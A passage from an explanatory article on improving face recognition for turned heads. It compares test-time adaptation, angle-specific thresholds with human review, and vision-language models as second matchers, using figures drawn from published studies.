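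The method also adds computation to each comparison, though the paper gives no timings. The redrawn face depends on the pose in the other photograph, so the system can't prepare it at enrolment and must run the generator for each pair. It also has to keep the enrolled photographs, which some operators delete for privacy reasons. Redrawing each portrait at a few fixed angles during enrolment would avoid most of this work but would need separate testing.

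### Adapting the network to incoming images

Test-time adaptation changes a few numbers inside the network while it is in use. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal value $x$:

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that value in the training images, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every incoming photograph is too dark, the stored mean and variance no longer fit the data. *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) updates the mean and variance from each new batch of photographs, using batches of 48 for the results below. It also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ so that each embedding is concentrated in fewer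 of its numbers.

They report gains of up to 41.5% under the most severe corruptions. That is a relative change, for an extreme loss of contrast. Accuracy rose from 55.35% to 78.32%, or by 23 percentage points. Results for the other corruptions at the same level were mixed:

| Strongest level of corruption | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 55.35% | 78.32% |
| Speckle noise | 62.57% | 79.58% |
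| Gaussian noise | 60.65% | 73.77% |
| Defocus blur | 65.62% | 63.85% |
| Zoom blur | 92.38% | 90.37% |
| Average of all ten corruptions | 75.95% | 80.81% |

At the mildest level, adaptation lowered the average slightly, from 97.73% to 97.65%. All these results come from 6,000 pairs of photographs of just 70 Korean celebrities, so the pairs are far from independent.

Seo and colleagues did not test whether adaptation reduces pose errors, and there is little reason to expect gains similar to those for low contrast. Low contrast shifts the network's internal values in much the same way for everyone, so one correction can suit a whole batch. People in a queue at a gate turn their heads in different directions, so one correction is unlikely to suit them all. The method also makes a person's embedding depend on the other photographs in the batch.

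Using a fixed threshold also causes problems. Under the strongest contrast change, the mean similarity before adaptation was 0.89 for genuine pairs and 0.88 for impostor pairs. After adaptation, it was 0.25 for genuine pairs and 0.10 for impostor pairs. With a threshold of 0.30, the original network would accept almost everyone, and the adapted one would reject most genuine pairs. Adaptation also requires access to the network's internal parameters, which buyers of commercial software rarely have.

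### A separate threshold for turned faces

Turned heads lower genuine scores, so it is tempting to lower the threshold just for them. Suppose that a tenth of the people at a gate turn their heads by more than 30 degrees. The operator tests 10,000 genuine and 100,000 impostor pairs, first with a threshold of 0.30 for everyone and then with 0.25 for turned faces. As another option, a human reviewer decides on turned faces that score between 0.25 and 0.30. In the CFP tests, people judged about 5% of frontal-profile pairs wrongly, so the example assumes the same error rate:

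| Outcome (illustrative) | 0.30 for everyone | 0.25 for turned faces | Review between 0.25 and 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections, 9,000 frontal pairs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False rejections, 1,000 turned pairs | 120 | 60 | 63 |
| False matches, 90,000 frontal pairs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| False matches, 10,000 turned pairs | 10 | 40 | about 12 |

The lower threshold halves the false rejections of turned faces but quadruples their FMR to 0.4%. Although the overall FMR rises only from 0.10% to 0.13%, an impostor can choose to turn his head, so the gate's security depends on its loosest threshold.

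A fairer rule sets the threshold for each range of angles so that the FMR stays the same. This may not help turned faces at all, because they need a higher threshold if, as Grother reports, false matches become more common as yaw increases. The operator needs enough impostor pairs in each range to check this, and ten false matches in 10,000 pairs are too few. Errors in the estimated yaw could also give someone near 30 degrees a different threshold from one photograph to the next.

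In the example, human review gives nearly the same benefit with almost none of the extra false matches. Reviewers make 90 decisions, 60 on genuine pairs and 30 on strangers. Real reviewers would probably make mistakes more than 5% of the time, because the system sends them the confusing cases. Grother and colleagues advise operators to match the number of alerts to the available staff and to plan for the combined errors of people and software. They also warn that reviewers get bored when real matches are rare. At a gate, an "unsure" answer should first prompt a request to face the camera, since a new photograph is faster than human review and adds information.

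### General models as a second matcher

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can compare two faces without special training. It is useful as a second matcher only if it correctly judges some of the pairs that the face recognition model gets wrong.

The results on turned heads are poor, but they come from fairly small open models. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether 27 such models could tell if two images showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each test set. The best model scored 75.28% on CPLFW and 86.93% on CFP-FP, against 92.08% and 98.27% for an ordinary face recognition network. The tight face crops may have put the general models at a disadvantage, since Sony and colleagues found that several general models did better when the picture also showed the hair, ears and shoulders.

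Newer models are much better on easy photographs. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 200,000 pairs from LFW, half of them genuine. Google's Gemma 4 had an equal error rate of 1.30%, against 5.57% for MagFace, a specialised network. But at a false match rate of 0.01%, Gemma 4 rejected 21.4% of genuine pairs and MagFace 6.2%. Gemma 4 mostly gives scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to set a strict threshold.

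The comparison is probably unfair to MagFace. Accepting more than 500 times as many strangers would lower its FNMR only from 6.2% to 5.57%, so about one genuine pair in 18 appears to fail at almost any sensible threshold. Sony and colleagues found that AdaFace rejected only 0.91% of genuine LFW pairs at an FMR of 0.01%. The most likely explanation for MagFace's failures is that the alignment software cropped the wrong person in photographs with several faces. Gemma 4 received the whole picture, so it could avoid that mistake. Its training data may also have included some of these well-known photographs.

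Speed is another obstacle. Each model tested in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) took about 20 days on a powerful graphics processor to compare 10,000 pairs of image sets from IJB-C. That is nearly three minutes per comparison, although each one involves many pairs of images. The best general model still had an equal error rate of 8.54%, compared with 5.13% for FaceLLM-8B, a different model tuned for faces.

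Adding two models' scores has given better results than replacing one model with the other. Sony and colleagues combined AdaFace with BLIP2, an older vision-language model that produces image embeddings, on 19,557 genuine and 15.6 million impostor pairs from IJB-C. At an FMR of one in a million, the FNMR fell from 26.8% to 14.2%. Adding BLIP2 to ArcFace lowered its FNMR from 17.0% to 14.1%. Much of AdaFace's gain therefore made up for its own weakness at this FMR, where only about 16 false matches determine the threshold. At an FMR of 0.01%, where the threshold is more reliable, adding BLIP2 lowered AdaFace's FNMR from 4.6% to 3.2%. Sony and colleagues did not report results by angle.

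Their tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, overstate its advantage over AdaFace. The researchers selected the 2,000 genuine and 2,000 impostor pairs from IJB-S, a surveillance dataset, that were hardest for AdaFace. GPT-4o answered 74.45% correctly and AdaFace 41.98%. AdaFace had wrongly accepted all 2,000 impostor pairs, so any other matcher was likely to do better on them. On the genuine pairs, AdaFace did slightly better than GPT-4o. When the researchers combined the two on all 4,489 genuine pairs and 20,000 randomly chosen impostor pairs, accuracy did not improve. Much stronger general models have appeared since, so the test is worth repeating.

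In a smaller experiment, Sony and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a second opinion on 200 LFW pairs, half of which AdaFace had misjudged. With a neutral question, it answered all 200 correctly. When the question included AdaFace's score and decision, it answered correctly on only 16 of the 100 pairs AdaFace had misjudged. An operator should therefore withhold the first system's answer from the second matcher, and probably from human reviewers too. The system also needs a rule for missing answers, since GPT-4o declined to score 221 of the 4,000 hard pairs.
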